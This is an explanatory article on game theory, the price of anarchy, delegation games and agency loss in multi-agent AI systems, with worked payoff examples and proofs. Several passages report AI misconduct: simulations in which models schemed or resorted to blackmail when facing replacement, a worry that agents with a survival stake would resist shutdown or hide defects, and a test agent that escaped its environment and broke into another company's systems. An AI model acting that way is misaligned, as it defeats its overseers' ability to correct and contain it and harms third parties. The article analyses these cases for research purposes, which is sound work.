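# Game theory and the price of anarchy in the design of multi-agent AI systems

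## Games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when each member pursues their own interest instead of following a common plan. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Computer scientists introduced the measure in 1999 with the Internet in mind, where no authority decides which route traffic takes. Researchers now apply it to AI systems too, as in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026).

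Most of the agents in question are language-model agents, meaning language models that act through tools or messages to complete a task. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, says that agents are taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and that they might plausibly come to deal with one another more than with people. An agent that takes the last slot in a calendar, or fills a server with jobs, changes what other agents can do for their own principals. Game theory offers a way to work out the effects of such choices.

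### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game specifies the players, the strategies available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Suppose two agents with different principals share a server. Each can pace its requests (cooperate) or flood the server (defect). The table shows the useful work done for each principal, with agent A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
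| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

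Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one agent alone switched to cooperation, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. None of the other three cells is an equilibrium, because in each at least one agent gains by switching to defection. An equilibrium need not be fair, and the players need not have agreed to it. Players may also randomise, choosing each action with some probability, and the definition then applies to their average payoffs.

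Social welfare is the total value to everyone counted, and whom to count is a choice. If only the two principals count, welfare is 2 at the equilibrium and 4 when both agents cooperate, so selfish play achieves half of what was possible. If flooding also wears out the server, and the server's owner counts, the loss is larger than half. Using the total is also a choice, since a designer might care more about the worst-off principal than about the sum.

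The table uses the same values to identify equilibria, which depend on what the agents pursue, and to measure welfare, which depends on what people actually receive. This is only right if each agent faithfully pursues its principal's interest.

### Two ways to score a game

In their textbook chapter on the subject, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, define the price of anarchy as the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome. The price of stability makes the same comparison with the best equilibrium. Write C(s) for the total cost of an outcome s and W(s) for its total welfare. Then the definitions look like this:

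| | For costs | For welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of anarchy | highest C(s) at any equilibrium ÷ lowest C(s) at any outcome | lowest W(s) at any equilibrium ÷ highest W(s) at any outcome |
| Price of stability | lowest C(s) at any equilibrium ÷ lowest C(s) at any outcome | highest W(s) at any equilibrium ÷ highest W(s) at any outcome |

A cost ratio is always at least 1 and a welfare fraction is always at most 1, and in both conventions 1 means no loss. The server game has only one equilibrium, so its price of anarchy and price of stability are both 1/2. Roughgarden and Tardos use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's cost is 4 at equilibrium but would be 2 if both cooperated, so the ratio is 8/4 = 2. Some writers invert the welfare fraction so that it is also at least 1, so readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

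The ratio depends on where the payoff scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in the server game changes no agent's incentives, but it raises the ratio from 2/4 to 22/24, so the measured loss falls from half to about 8%. The ratio is therefore meaningful only when payoffs have a meaningful zero, as seconds of delay and dollars spent do. For payoffs that only rank outcomes, it is close to arbitrary.

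The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ when a game has more than one equilibrium. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives an example with network links that also works with data subscriptions. Ten agents each need access to one of two equivalent databases. One costs $1,000 and the other $101, and the agents that choose a database split its price equally.

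If all ten agents pick the cheap database, each pays $10.10 and none would save by switching. If all ten pick the expensive one, each pays $100, but an agent that switched alone would pay the full $101, so none switches. Both outcomes are equilibria, and there are no others unless agents randomise. The price of anarchy is 1,000/101, or about 9.9, and the price of stability is 1. If there are more agents and the prices are adjusted to match, the price of anarchy grows roughly in proportion to their number, while the price of stability remains 1.

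This difference matters in practice because someone can often suggest a solution first. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that in a network, a protocol usually does this in effect, proposing a joint solution that each user can accept or abandon. The best equilibrium is the best proposal that no user will abandon. A platform that set the cheap database as the default for all ten agents would get the good outcome at no further cost.

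Defaults do not always lead agents to the optimum. In a variant of the example, the only shared database is the $101 one, and each agent also has a private alternative that costs $100 for the first agent, $50 for the second, $33.33 for the third, and so on down to $10 for the tenth. Sharing is still the cheapest plan for the group. But the tenth agent's share would be $10.10, so it switches to its $10 private alternative. The ninth agent's share then rises to $11.22, above its private price of $11.11, so it leaves too. The rest follow one by one, until the ten agents together pay about $293. No other equilibrium exists, so the price of stability is about 2.9, and a designer who could recommend any outcome but not enforce it could do no better.

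### A thousand agents and two endpoints

The standard illustration of the price of anarchy goes back to a 1920 example about roads by the economist Arthur Pigou. In an AI version, a thousand agents each need an answer from a model and can send the request to either of two endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests. The slow endpoint always takes 1 second, and the fast one takes x/1000 seconds when x agents use it. This is a congestion game, in which players choose resources and how well a resource serves each player depends on how many players use it.

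The fast endpoint never takes longer than 1 second, even with all thousand agents on it, so an agent that cares only about its own delay has no reason to use the slow one. All thousand use the fast endpoint, and each waits 1 second, as long as it would on the slow endpoint. The total delay is 1,000 agent-seconds.

Now suppose a planner sends x agents to the fast endpoint and the rest to the slow one. The total delay is

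T(x) = x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1 = 750 + (x − 500)²/1000.

The squared term is never negative and is zero at x = 500, so the planner does best by splitting the agents evenly. The 500 agents on the fast endpoint each wait half a second and the other 500 each wait 1 second, for a total of 750 seconds. The price of anarchy is 1000/750 = 4/3.

Under the planner's split, half the agents wait as long as they would at the selfish equilibrium and the other half wait half as long, so nobody is worse off. But the split is unstable, because an agent on the slow endpoint can switch and cut its own delay from 1 second to 0.501, a saving of 0.499. The switch adds a thousandth of a second to the wait of each of the 500 agents already on the fast endpoint, a total of 0.5 seconds, so the group ends up slightly worse off. Other agents on the slow endpoint have the same incentive, and each switch does more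 net harm than the last. When 750 agents already use the fast endpoint, one more saves itself 0.249 seconds and adds 0.75 seconds to the others' combined wait.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) shows that the total delay added by extra traffic has two parts, the delay the newcomer suffers and the delay it causes everyone else. An optimal plan accounts for both, but a selfish player ignores the delay it causes others. Tolls work by charging for that delay.

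With exactly a thousand agents, the last one is indifferent between the endpoints, so 999 agents on the fast endpoint and 1 on the slow one is also an equilibrium, with a total of 999.001. The worst equilibrium still has a total of 1,000, so the ratio is still 4/3. The usual textbook version has so many players that each one's effect is negligible. The equilibrium is then unique, so the price of stability is also 4/3. A better default would therefore not help here, unlike in the two-database example.

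### Where the measure came from

It was well known by the 1990s that selfish traffic is inefficient. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) cites Dupuit in 1849, Pigou in 1920 and Knight in 1924 for the point that road users do not bear the delay they cause others. But there was no general way to measure the inefficiency until *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the ratio of the worst Nash equilibrium to the social optimum.

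Theorists in computer science already measured how much an algorithm loses because it lacks computing time or information about the future, by comparing its worst result with the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a similar measure for a lack of coordination. They studied agents that send traffic over parallel links, and judged the outcome by the load on the busiest link. For two identical links, the ratio of this load in the worst equilibrium to the optimum is 3/2, however many agents there are. They called it the "coordination ratio". The journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), instead uses "price of anarchy", a name that Papadimitriou had introduced in a 2001 paper and that had since become standard.

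The measure caught on largely because Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio of 4/3 in Pigou's two-road example is the worst possible for a network of any size in which delay rises linearly with traffic. If delay can rise ever more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. Correa and colleagues called the finding a welcome surprise, since one might have expected a large network with many competing users to do far worse than two roads.

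The price of anarchy compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou note that earlier work had compared it with the best one, which makes sense for someone who can steer the players. But a company that opens an endpoint to the agents of a thousand strangers can't choose which equilibrium they settle into, and may not even be able to list the equilibria. A bound on the price of anarchy covers all of them. If the bound is close to 1, central control would improve the outcome little, and the company doesn't need to build it.

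A large price of anarchy is harder to interpret, because a single very bad equilibrium can produce it even if agents would almost never end up there. An average over equilibria would be more informative, but Roughgarden and Tardos wrote in 2007 that such averages are notoriously hard to define usefully and that nobody had yet made the approach work. The price of anarchy is therefore more useful as a guarantee than as a prediction, and the guarantee holds only if the agents reach an equilibrium.

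### When a group of AI agents is a game

Agents working in the same place are playing a game, in the sense that matters here, only if their objectives differ. The plainest case is agents with different principals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a test environment in which between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent, and all the agents draw on one overnight budget of model usage that is too small for everybody's jobs. The agents are the players. Their strategies include submitting, shrinking and killing jobs, and each agent's payoff is how well its own user's work turns out. If a single coordinator serves all the users instead, the budget is just as tight, but there is no longer a game because only one player decides how to divide it.

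Agents with different goals are separate players, even if they run on the same model. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press article, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave three of the company's Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project, and the agents came into conflict.

Having a single owner does not remove the problem. If a firm trains two coding agents and rewards each for the number of its own changes that enter the codebase, the agents become rivals for the reviewers' time, even if the firm did not intend this. Agents' goals can also diverge without anyone assigning them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list competition and human training data among the sources of undesirable dispositions in agents. They also warn that a group may develop goals that no individual member has. It is then no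 longer obvious who the players are, and an analysis that treats each agent as a separate player could overlook the group, which may be the player that matters.

Even agents that share one objective can fail. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and keep the word conflict for failures among agents whose goals differ. Game theory can represent a team with a shared objective as a game in which all players receive the same payoff. The best outcome is then always an equilibrium, since no player can improve on the highest payoff, so the price of stability is exactly 1. The price of anarchy may be worse, because the team can also settle in an inferior equilibrium that no player can improve by changing strategy alone.

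Two agents each have one job to run and can choose between two identical servers. Both want the busier server to carry as little as possible. If they split up, the busier server's load is 1. If they can't communicate and each flips a coin, they collide half the time, and the average load on the busier server is 1.5. The coin-flipping is an equilibrium because, when one agent flips a coin, the other does equally well on either server. This example gives Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's ratio of 3/2, and here the price of anarchy does capture the miscoordination.

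Suppose that both agents start on the same server, notice the collision, and move to the other one, then notice again and move back. The load on the busier server is 2 every time, which is worse than the price of anarchy allows for, because the price of anarchy only counts equilibria. Sharing a server is not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by moving while the other stayed put. Two copies of one model that follow the same reasoning at the same moment could plausibly behave like this, and a guarantee of 3/2 would not cover this behavior.

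## Why well-aligned agents can still produce a poor joint result

In the server game, each agent was assumed to want exactly what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) drops this assumption. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent make all its choices. Every outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents, which determines which outcome they reach, and another for the principals, which measures how good that outcome is.

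In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. Both cars prefer the Autobahn, and both lose something if they take the same road. The passenger in the first car, however, would rather see the beach.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autobahn, Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
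| Beachfront, Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. The cars then get a total of 6 out of a possible 8, a price of anarchy of 3/4, but the passengers get only 5 out of a possible 10. The plain price of anarchy is calculated from the players' payoffs, so someone who used the cars' objectives would put the loss at a quarter, when the passengers actually lose half.

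### Four measures and a bound

Sourbut and colleagues separate control, which concerns one principal and its agent, from cooperation, which concerns the agents as a group. They split each into alignment and capability.

For control, individual alignment (IA) measures how close the agent's preferences are to its principal's. Multiplying payoffs by ten or adding a constant doesn't change what anyone would choose, so IA puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale before taking the distance between them. IA is 1 minus half that distance, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. The first car has an IA of 1/3 and the second 5/6. Individual capability (IC) measures how well the agent pursues its own preferences, whatever they are. An agent that always makes its best response to the others has an IC of 1.

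For cooperation, collective alignment (CA) rises as each agent's preferences get closer to those of an imaginary agent that pursues the group's total payoff. Collective capability (CC) measures how much better the agents do than they would by playing selfishly, through means such as communication, commitments or norms. Selfish play gives the cars 6 and their best outcome gives 8, so cars that could always secure at least 7, halfway between the two, would have a CC of 0.5.

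Let L be the average loss per principal, compared with the best outcome for the principals. The bound is

L ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

Here n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. The agents' best possible average payoff is w*, their average payoff at their worst Nash equilibrium is w₀, and the lowest average payoff that their imperfect responses allow is w_ε.

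The first term is the loss from misalignment. Inside the brackets, w₀ − w_ε is the loss from individual mistakes, and the last part is the loss from failing to cooperate. The gap w* − w₀ is the price of anarchy written as a difference instead of a ratio. R accounts for a mismatch in how much weight each principal gets, which an example below explains.

The mistakes term can be large even when each agent's mistakes are small. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium is the best possible outcome, but in which agents that fall slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst.

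### Which failure causes which loss

In the server game, each principal gets 2 if both agents pace their requests and 1 if both flood the server. If only one agent floods, its principal gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, but have no means of cooperating, the terms for misalignment and mistakes are zero. The bound then reduces to w* − w₀ = 2 − 1 = 1 per principal, which is exactly what each principal loses when both agents flood.

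Better alignment can't recover any of this loss, because each agent is already doing the best it can for its own principal, even where that principal's interests conflict with everyone else's. Sourbut and colleagues show that, with other payoffs, perfectly aligned agents in a prisoner's dilemma can lose almost all of the attainable welfare.

Agents can produce a poor joint result even when their principals want nearly the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum and both receive roughly the lower one, but whoever names the lower sum gets slightly more. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both name the smallest sum. As the number of sums to choose from grows, the players' preferences become almost identical, but the loss approaches the full difference between the best and worst payoffs.

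Now suppose agent A is misaligned. Its training rewarded completed requests, useful or not, and it has a third option, padding its work with junk requests. If B paces, padding completes 5 requests, of which 1 is useful to A's principal, and B's principal gets nothing. If B floods, padding completes 3 requests, none of them useful, and B's principal gets 1. Every request completed under A's other two options is still useful.

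Padding is now A's best choice whatever B does, and flooding is still B's best choice. Together, the principals get only 1 of the 4 units available. The next table shows what each repair would achieve. "Cooperation" means that the agents choose the outcome with the highest combined payoff for themselves.

| Repair | What the agents do | Principals' total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A pads, B floods | 1 |
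| Alignment only | Both flood | 2 |
| Cooperation only | A pads, B paces | 1 |
| Both | Both pace | 4 |

Fixing A's objective recovers 1 of the 3 lost units. The other 2 are lost to the dilemma until the agents can also cooperate. Cooperation without that fix recovers nothing, because B's restraint only gives A more room for junk. Little of this loss shows in the agents' own payoffs. Without either repair, the agents get 4 out of a possible 5, while their principals get 1 out of a possible 4.

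The bound is no longer tight here. With the distance that Sourbut and colleagues use in their worked example, A's alignment is 1/3 and the bound allows an average loss of 2.5 per principal. The actual loss is 1.5, the worst the game can produce. So the bound is more useful for identifying the sources of loss than for predicting its size.

A misaligned agent can help the group. If agent A always paced its requests, the principals' total would rise from 2 to 3, but A's own principal would get 0 and would presumably replace it.

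Even alignment and cooperation together are not quite enough. Sourbut (2024), in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, recalls that the team had expected them to be, but could prove only that no principal could then gain without another losing. The missing condition is calibration. If the agents' weights also match, R is zero. Suppose instead that both agents are aligned, but A's payoffs are ten times as large as B's for the same useful work. The agents' total payoff is then highest when A floods and B paces (30, against 22 if both pace). Choosing this outcome is perfect cooperation as measured by the agents' own payoffs, but it gives their principals 3 and 0 instead of 2 each.

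### What the simulations found

Sourbut and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated games, not on language models. They fixed three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games at each value, with about ten possible outcomes per game. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, although the bound became looser.

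When the measures were estimated from samples of play, as they would have to be in an audit of real agents, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an auditor needs to know what the agents could have achieved, and agents that always play the same way never reveal it. The method needs everyone's payoffs and observations of the agents acting both alone and together, and few people will have all of this for deployed agents.

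The agents are also fixed in the model. When principals can choose which agents to deploy, they first play a game over that choice, and a mediator might help them in it.

### Agency loss

In many other multi-agent systems, a supervisor agent splits a job among specialised sub-agents and combines their answers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that the economic theory of delegation fits these systems, because the sub-agents have information the supervisor lacks and may have different goals. The result is agency loss, the gap between the outcome the delegating party intended and the one it gets. That party may be a person or, as here, another language model.

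Hidden information has several sources. A sub-agent may have read more than fits into the supervisor's context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Its reasoning may be invisible or may misrepresent how it reached its answer, and nobody can reliably determine its goals from its parameters. Economists distinguish adverse selection, where an agent hides its type before it gets the job, from moral hazard, where it hides what it does afterwards.

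Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a mine owner who can't see whether a miner works hard. A find is worth either $500 or $2,000, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from 1/3 to 2/3, which adds $500 on average. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make the miner work hard. The bonus costs the owner about $67 on average, so the owner recovers only about $433 of the $500 lost to shirking.

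Rauba and colleagues argue that reading everything sub-agents do takes a supervisor a lot of resources, and that if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. This seems right for large jobs, though a supervisor can still check samples. Their case that agents' goals differ from those of whoever delegates to them is weaker, because it rests largely on simulations in which models schemed or resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Those experiments show that agents can act against the people they work for, but not how much agency loss to expect in ordinary work.

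Long chains of delegation could make the joint result worse. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models the gap between the last agent's objective and the original principal's welfare as the sum of the gaps introduced at each step. Those gaps can cancel out, but they add up if, for example, every agent in the chain slightly overvalues speed.

Agency loss and the price of anarchy are different losses, and one can be zero while the other is large. In the server game with aligned agents, half the welfare is lost, yet a principal who audited its own agent would find nothing to correct. The two losses are harder to tell apart when all the agents have the same supervisor. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that agents with shared tasks, tools or memory may duplicate work, contradict one another or contaminate what they share. From the outside, these problems could look the same whether the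 agents had different goals or merely failed to coordinate.

### Do the agents have anything at stake?

This analysis treats agents as players with payoffs, but one could object that a language model has nothing to win or lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect, and that prison can't deter it. When it does harm, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Engineers may retrain it afterwards to repair the fault, but the prospect of retraining didn't influence its decision. He also thinks it unwise to give agents a stake in their own survival, since they might then resist shutdown or hide their defects.

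One reply is that game theory doesn't require agents to have a stake in this sense. Payoffs describe an agent's choices, so any agent that chooses consistently enough has them, whether or not it cares about anything. Sourbut treats the utilities of agents in delegation games this way, as the preferences implicit in their decisions rather than their wellbeing. DeBardeleben's own leading example supports this reply. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions. He notes that the agent was still pursuing its assigned objective. That objective explains what the agent did, even though it had nothing to lose.

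Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models' choices are consistent. Each model could either take a sure reward of 0.35 or pay a cost to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Uncovering it earned the team a reward of 1, of which the model received a stated share. At a cost of 0.10, a self-interested model should therefore help only if its share is above 0.45. Across nine costs, the share at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping differed from the self-interested threshold by only 0.013 on average, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra differed by 0.024.

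Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 97.9% of the cases in which helping lowered its reward, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. This could still be consistent play by an agent that values the other agent's safety above its assigned payoff. But in a version where it had to rely on a real partner instead of a scripted one, its rate of helping fell from 55.6% when helping carried no penalty to 5.6% when the penalty was 0.15. Both results are hard to explain with one simple set of payoffs. Models' preferred strategies can also shift with the language of the prompt, as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports. So a designer can treat agents as players, but has to infer their payoffs from their behavior rather than from their instructions.

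The other reply is that the agent's provider has a stake. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) model an agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the work, on the grounds that its provider is a business that does so. They concede that an agent's own response to incentives depends on its training. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after the company let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. But people at Anthropic made those changes, so the episode is better evidence about the provider's incentives than about the agent's.

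This second reply is enough for a game between companies, but it only partly answers DeBardeleben's objection. He accepts that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but adds that liability must shape the deployment before the agent acts. A fine or toll that a principal pays will change its agent's behavior only if someone builds that cost into the agent's training, instructions or permissions.

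## How limits on the efficiency loss are proved

A platform rarely knows how many outside agents will come or what they will need, so a useful limit on the price of anarchy has to hold for a whole class of games. The best-understood class is congestion games, which include the two-endpoint example. In the general version, each agent picks a set of resources, such as the services its task requires, and its cost is the sum of their delays.

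### Rosenthal's potential function

A limit on the worst equilibrium would be of little use if there were no equilibrium, and some games have none unless players randomise. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Write xₑ for the number of agents on resource e, and cₑ(x) for the delay each of them suffers when x agents use it. Rosenthal's potential function is

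Φ(s) = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)].

Suppose an agent leaves a server that five agents use and joins one that three use. Φ loses the term c(5), the agent's old delay, and gains the term c(4), its new delay. So Φ changes by the same amount as the agent's own delay. If agents switch one at a time, and only when switching shortens their own delay, Φ falls with every switch. There are finitely many outcomes, so the switching must eventually stop, at an outcome where no agent can shorten its delay by switching alone.

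The potential and the total delay can move in opposite directions. In the two-endpoint example, the planner's even split has a total delay of 750 and a potential of about 625. With all thousand agents on the fast endpoint, the total delay is 1,000 but the potential is only about 500. Selfish switching lowers the potential, which in this example raises the total delay.

For delays of the form ax + b, with a and b not negative, the potential Φ is always between half the total delay and the whole of it. The outcome with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its total delay is at most twice its potential. That potential is no higher than the optimum's, which is at most the optimum's total delay. This equilibrium's total delay is therefore at most twice the optimum's, so the price of stability is at most 2.

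The argument holds only if agents move one at a time, so it doesn't cover the two copies of one model that keep jumping between servers together. Even when agents move one at a time, the number of switches can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### A three-step proof

Many of the known limits on the price of anarchy rest on the same short argument. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, isolated the condition behind it and called it smoothness. Write Cᵢ(s) for agent i's cost in outcome s, and C(s) for the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

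Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

Here (s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is the outcome in which agent i switches to its part in s* and everyone else stays at s. The left side adds up the cost each agent would have if only that agent switched. If λ and μ are small, agents can't raise each other's costs much.

Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the optimum.

1. C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), because the total cost is the sum of the agents' costs.
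2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because at an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone, and switching to its part in the optimum is one of the things it could do.
3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), because the game is smooth.

Together these give C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s). Subtracting μ·C(s) from both sides leaves (1 − μ)·C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*). If μ is less than 1, dividing gives

C(s) / C(s*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ).

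The work in any particular case lies in finding a pair (λ, μ) that satisfies the condition.

### Linear delays and the limit of 5/2

Take a resource whose delay is x seconds when x agents use it. Suppose the optimum puts y agents there and the equilibrium puts z. Then y agents try out this resource, and each finds at most z + 1 agents on it, counting itself. Their trial costs add up to at most y(z + 1), while the resource contributes y² to the optimum's total and z² to the equilibrium's. So the game is smooth if

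y(z + 1) ≤ λy² + μz²

for all whole numbers y and z. The pair λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 works. When y is 1, the right side exceeds the left by (z − 1)(z − 2)/3, which is never negative for a whole number z and is zero when z is 1 or 2. For larger y there is room to spare. The inequality also holds for any delay of the form ax + b.

Summing over all resources gives the smoothness condition, and the limit is (5/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 5/2 for any number of agents and resources. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein and, independently, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias published this result in 2005.

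Three agents are enough to reach the limit. The following game, based on an example that Roughgarden takes from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, has six services. Each service takes x seconds when x agents use it, and each agent can complete its task with a short plan or a long one.

| Agent | Short plan | Long plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | U1, V1 | U2, V2, V3 |
| B | U2, V2 | U3, V3, V1 |
| C | U3, V3 | U1, V1, V2 |

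If all three use their short plans, no two agents share a service, so each waits 2 seconds, for a total of 6. If all three use their long plans, each U service has one user and each V service has two, so each agent waits 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 seconds, for a total of 15. If agent A alone switches back to its short plan, it shares U1 with agent C and V1 with both of the others, so it still waits 2 + 3 = 5 seconds. The long plans are therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio is 15/6 = 5/2.

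Agent A is indifferent here, but the example doesn't depend on the tie. If the U services were 1% slower, each agent would strictly prefer to stay with its long plan, and the ratio would fall only to about 2.49.

The short plans are also an equilibrium, because if only one agent switched to its long plan, it would wait 6 seconds instead of 2. The price of stability is 1, so a good default would avoid the loss entirely.

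### Many small users

With a very large number of agents, one more or less on a resource makes no difference to its delay, so the "+ 1" disappears. The condition becomes yz ≤ λy² + μz², which holds for λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 because y² + z²/4 − yz = (y − z/2)², which is never negative. The limit is therefore 1 / (1 − 1/4) = 4/3, which Roughgarden and Tardos found with a longer proof. The two sides are equal when the equilibrium puts twice as many agents on a resource as the optimum does, as at the fast endpoint (1,000 against 500).

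The loss can be larger with a few big agents because each is deterred from switching plans by the congestion it would add. In the three-agent game, V1 has two users when everyone follows a long plan, but agent A would face a delay of 3 seconds there because it would be the third user. Tiny agents add almost no congestion, so they are not deterred in this way. So 4/3 is the right limit for thousands of small requests, and 5/2 is the safer one for a handful of agents that each run heavy jobs.

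The loss can be lower than 5/2 even with a small number of agents. Roughgarden notes that if every agent needs just one server and all can choose from the same set, the average wait in the worst pure equilibrium with linear delays is only 4/3 of the optimum. A smoothness proof can't establish this limit because it would also have to cover randomised equilibria, which can be worse. For example, if two agents each flip a coin to choose between two identical servers, their average wait is 3/2 of the optimum.

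### Steeper delays

The limits rise quickly when delays are not linear. Suppose the fast endpoint takes (x/1000)^d seconds when x of the thousand agents use it. All the selfish agents still use it and wait 1 second each. But as d rises, a planner can make the fast endpoint much faster by diverting a small share of the agents.

| d | Share the planner sends to the fast endpoint | Average delay under the plan | Price of anarchy |
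| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 s | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.62 s | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.53 s | 1.90 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.28 s | 3.51 |

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that these ratios are the worst possible for many small users, however complicated the network, when delays are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients. The ratio grows roughly like d/ln d. With a few large agents, the ratio is much worse and grows exponentially with d.

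Servers that fill up have even steeper curves. In a standard queueing model, a server that can handle u requests per second has an average delay of 1/(u − x) seconds when x arrive per second. If the smallest server can handle u and total traffic never exceeds R, which must be below u, then Roughgarden shows that the price of anarchy is at most

½ · (1 + √(u / (u − R))).

With a capacity of 100 requests per second, the bound on the price of anarchy is about 1.2 if traffic stays below 50, about 2.1 if it can reach 90, and 5.5 if it can reach 99. An operator with plenty of spare capacity therefore has little to gain from controlling how requests are routed.

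For delays of arbitrary steepness there is no finite limit, but Roughgarden and Tardos found a different kind of guarantee. The total delay of selfish traffic is never more than that of optimally routed traffic of twice the volume, provided that users are small and delays never fall as traffic rises. A short proof uses the inequality

c(x)·x* ≤ c(x*)·x* + c(x)·x.

If x* is at least x, the first term on the right is at least as large as the left side, and otherwise the second is. This is smoothness with λ = μ = 1, which gives no bound in the ordinary formula because 1 − μ is zero. But we can still compare the equilibrium s with a plan s* for twice the traffic. Each agent has two counterparts in the plan, and at the equilibrium it would gain nothing by switching to either one's route. Summing over all agents and both counterparts, then applying the inequality, gives 2·C(s) ≤ C(s*) + C(s), so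 C(s) ≤ C(s*).

With d = 10 in the example above, a thousand selfish agents have a total delay of 1,000 agent-seconds, while the lowest total delay a planner could achieve with two thousand agents is about 1,285 agent-seconds.

In the queueing model, this means that doubling the capacity of every server reduces total delay at least as much as perfect central control of the original servers would. A doubled server has a delay of 1/(2u − x), which is half the delay of the original server with half the traffic. Selfish agents on the doubled servers therefore have the same total delay as half as many selfish agents on the original servers. That total is at most the total delay for all the agents under central control of the original servers.

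### When an extra option hurts everyone

More capacity helps in that case, but adding an option can make every agent worse off. This is Braess's paradox. The numbers in the following version come from Roughgarden and Tardos.

A thousand agents each need to run a search and then an analysis, using one of two pipelines. Pipeline 1 has a shared search service, which takes x/1000 seconds when x agents use it, followed by a dedicated analysis that always takes 1 second. Pipeline 2 has a dedicated search that always takes 1 second, followed by a shared analysis service that takes x/1000 seconds when x agents use it. The file formats differ, so an agent can't switch pipelines between the two steps. At equilibrium, 500 agents use each pipeline and everyone waits 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 seconds, which is the lowest average wait that even a central planner could achieve.

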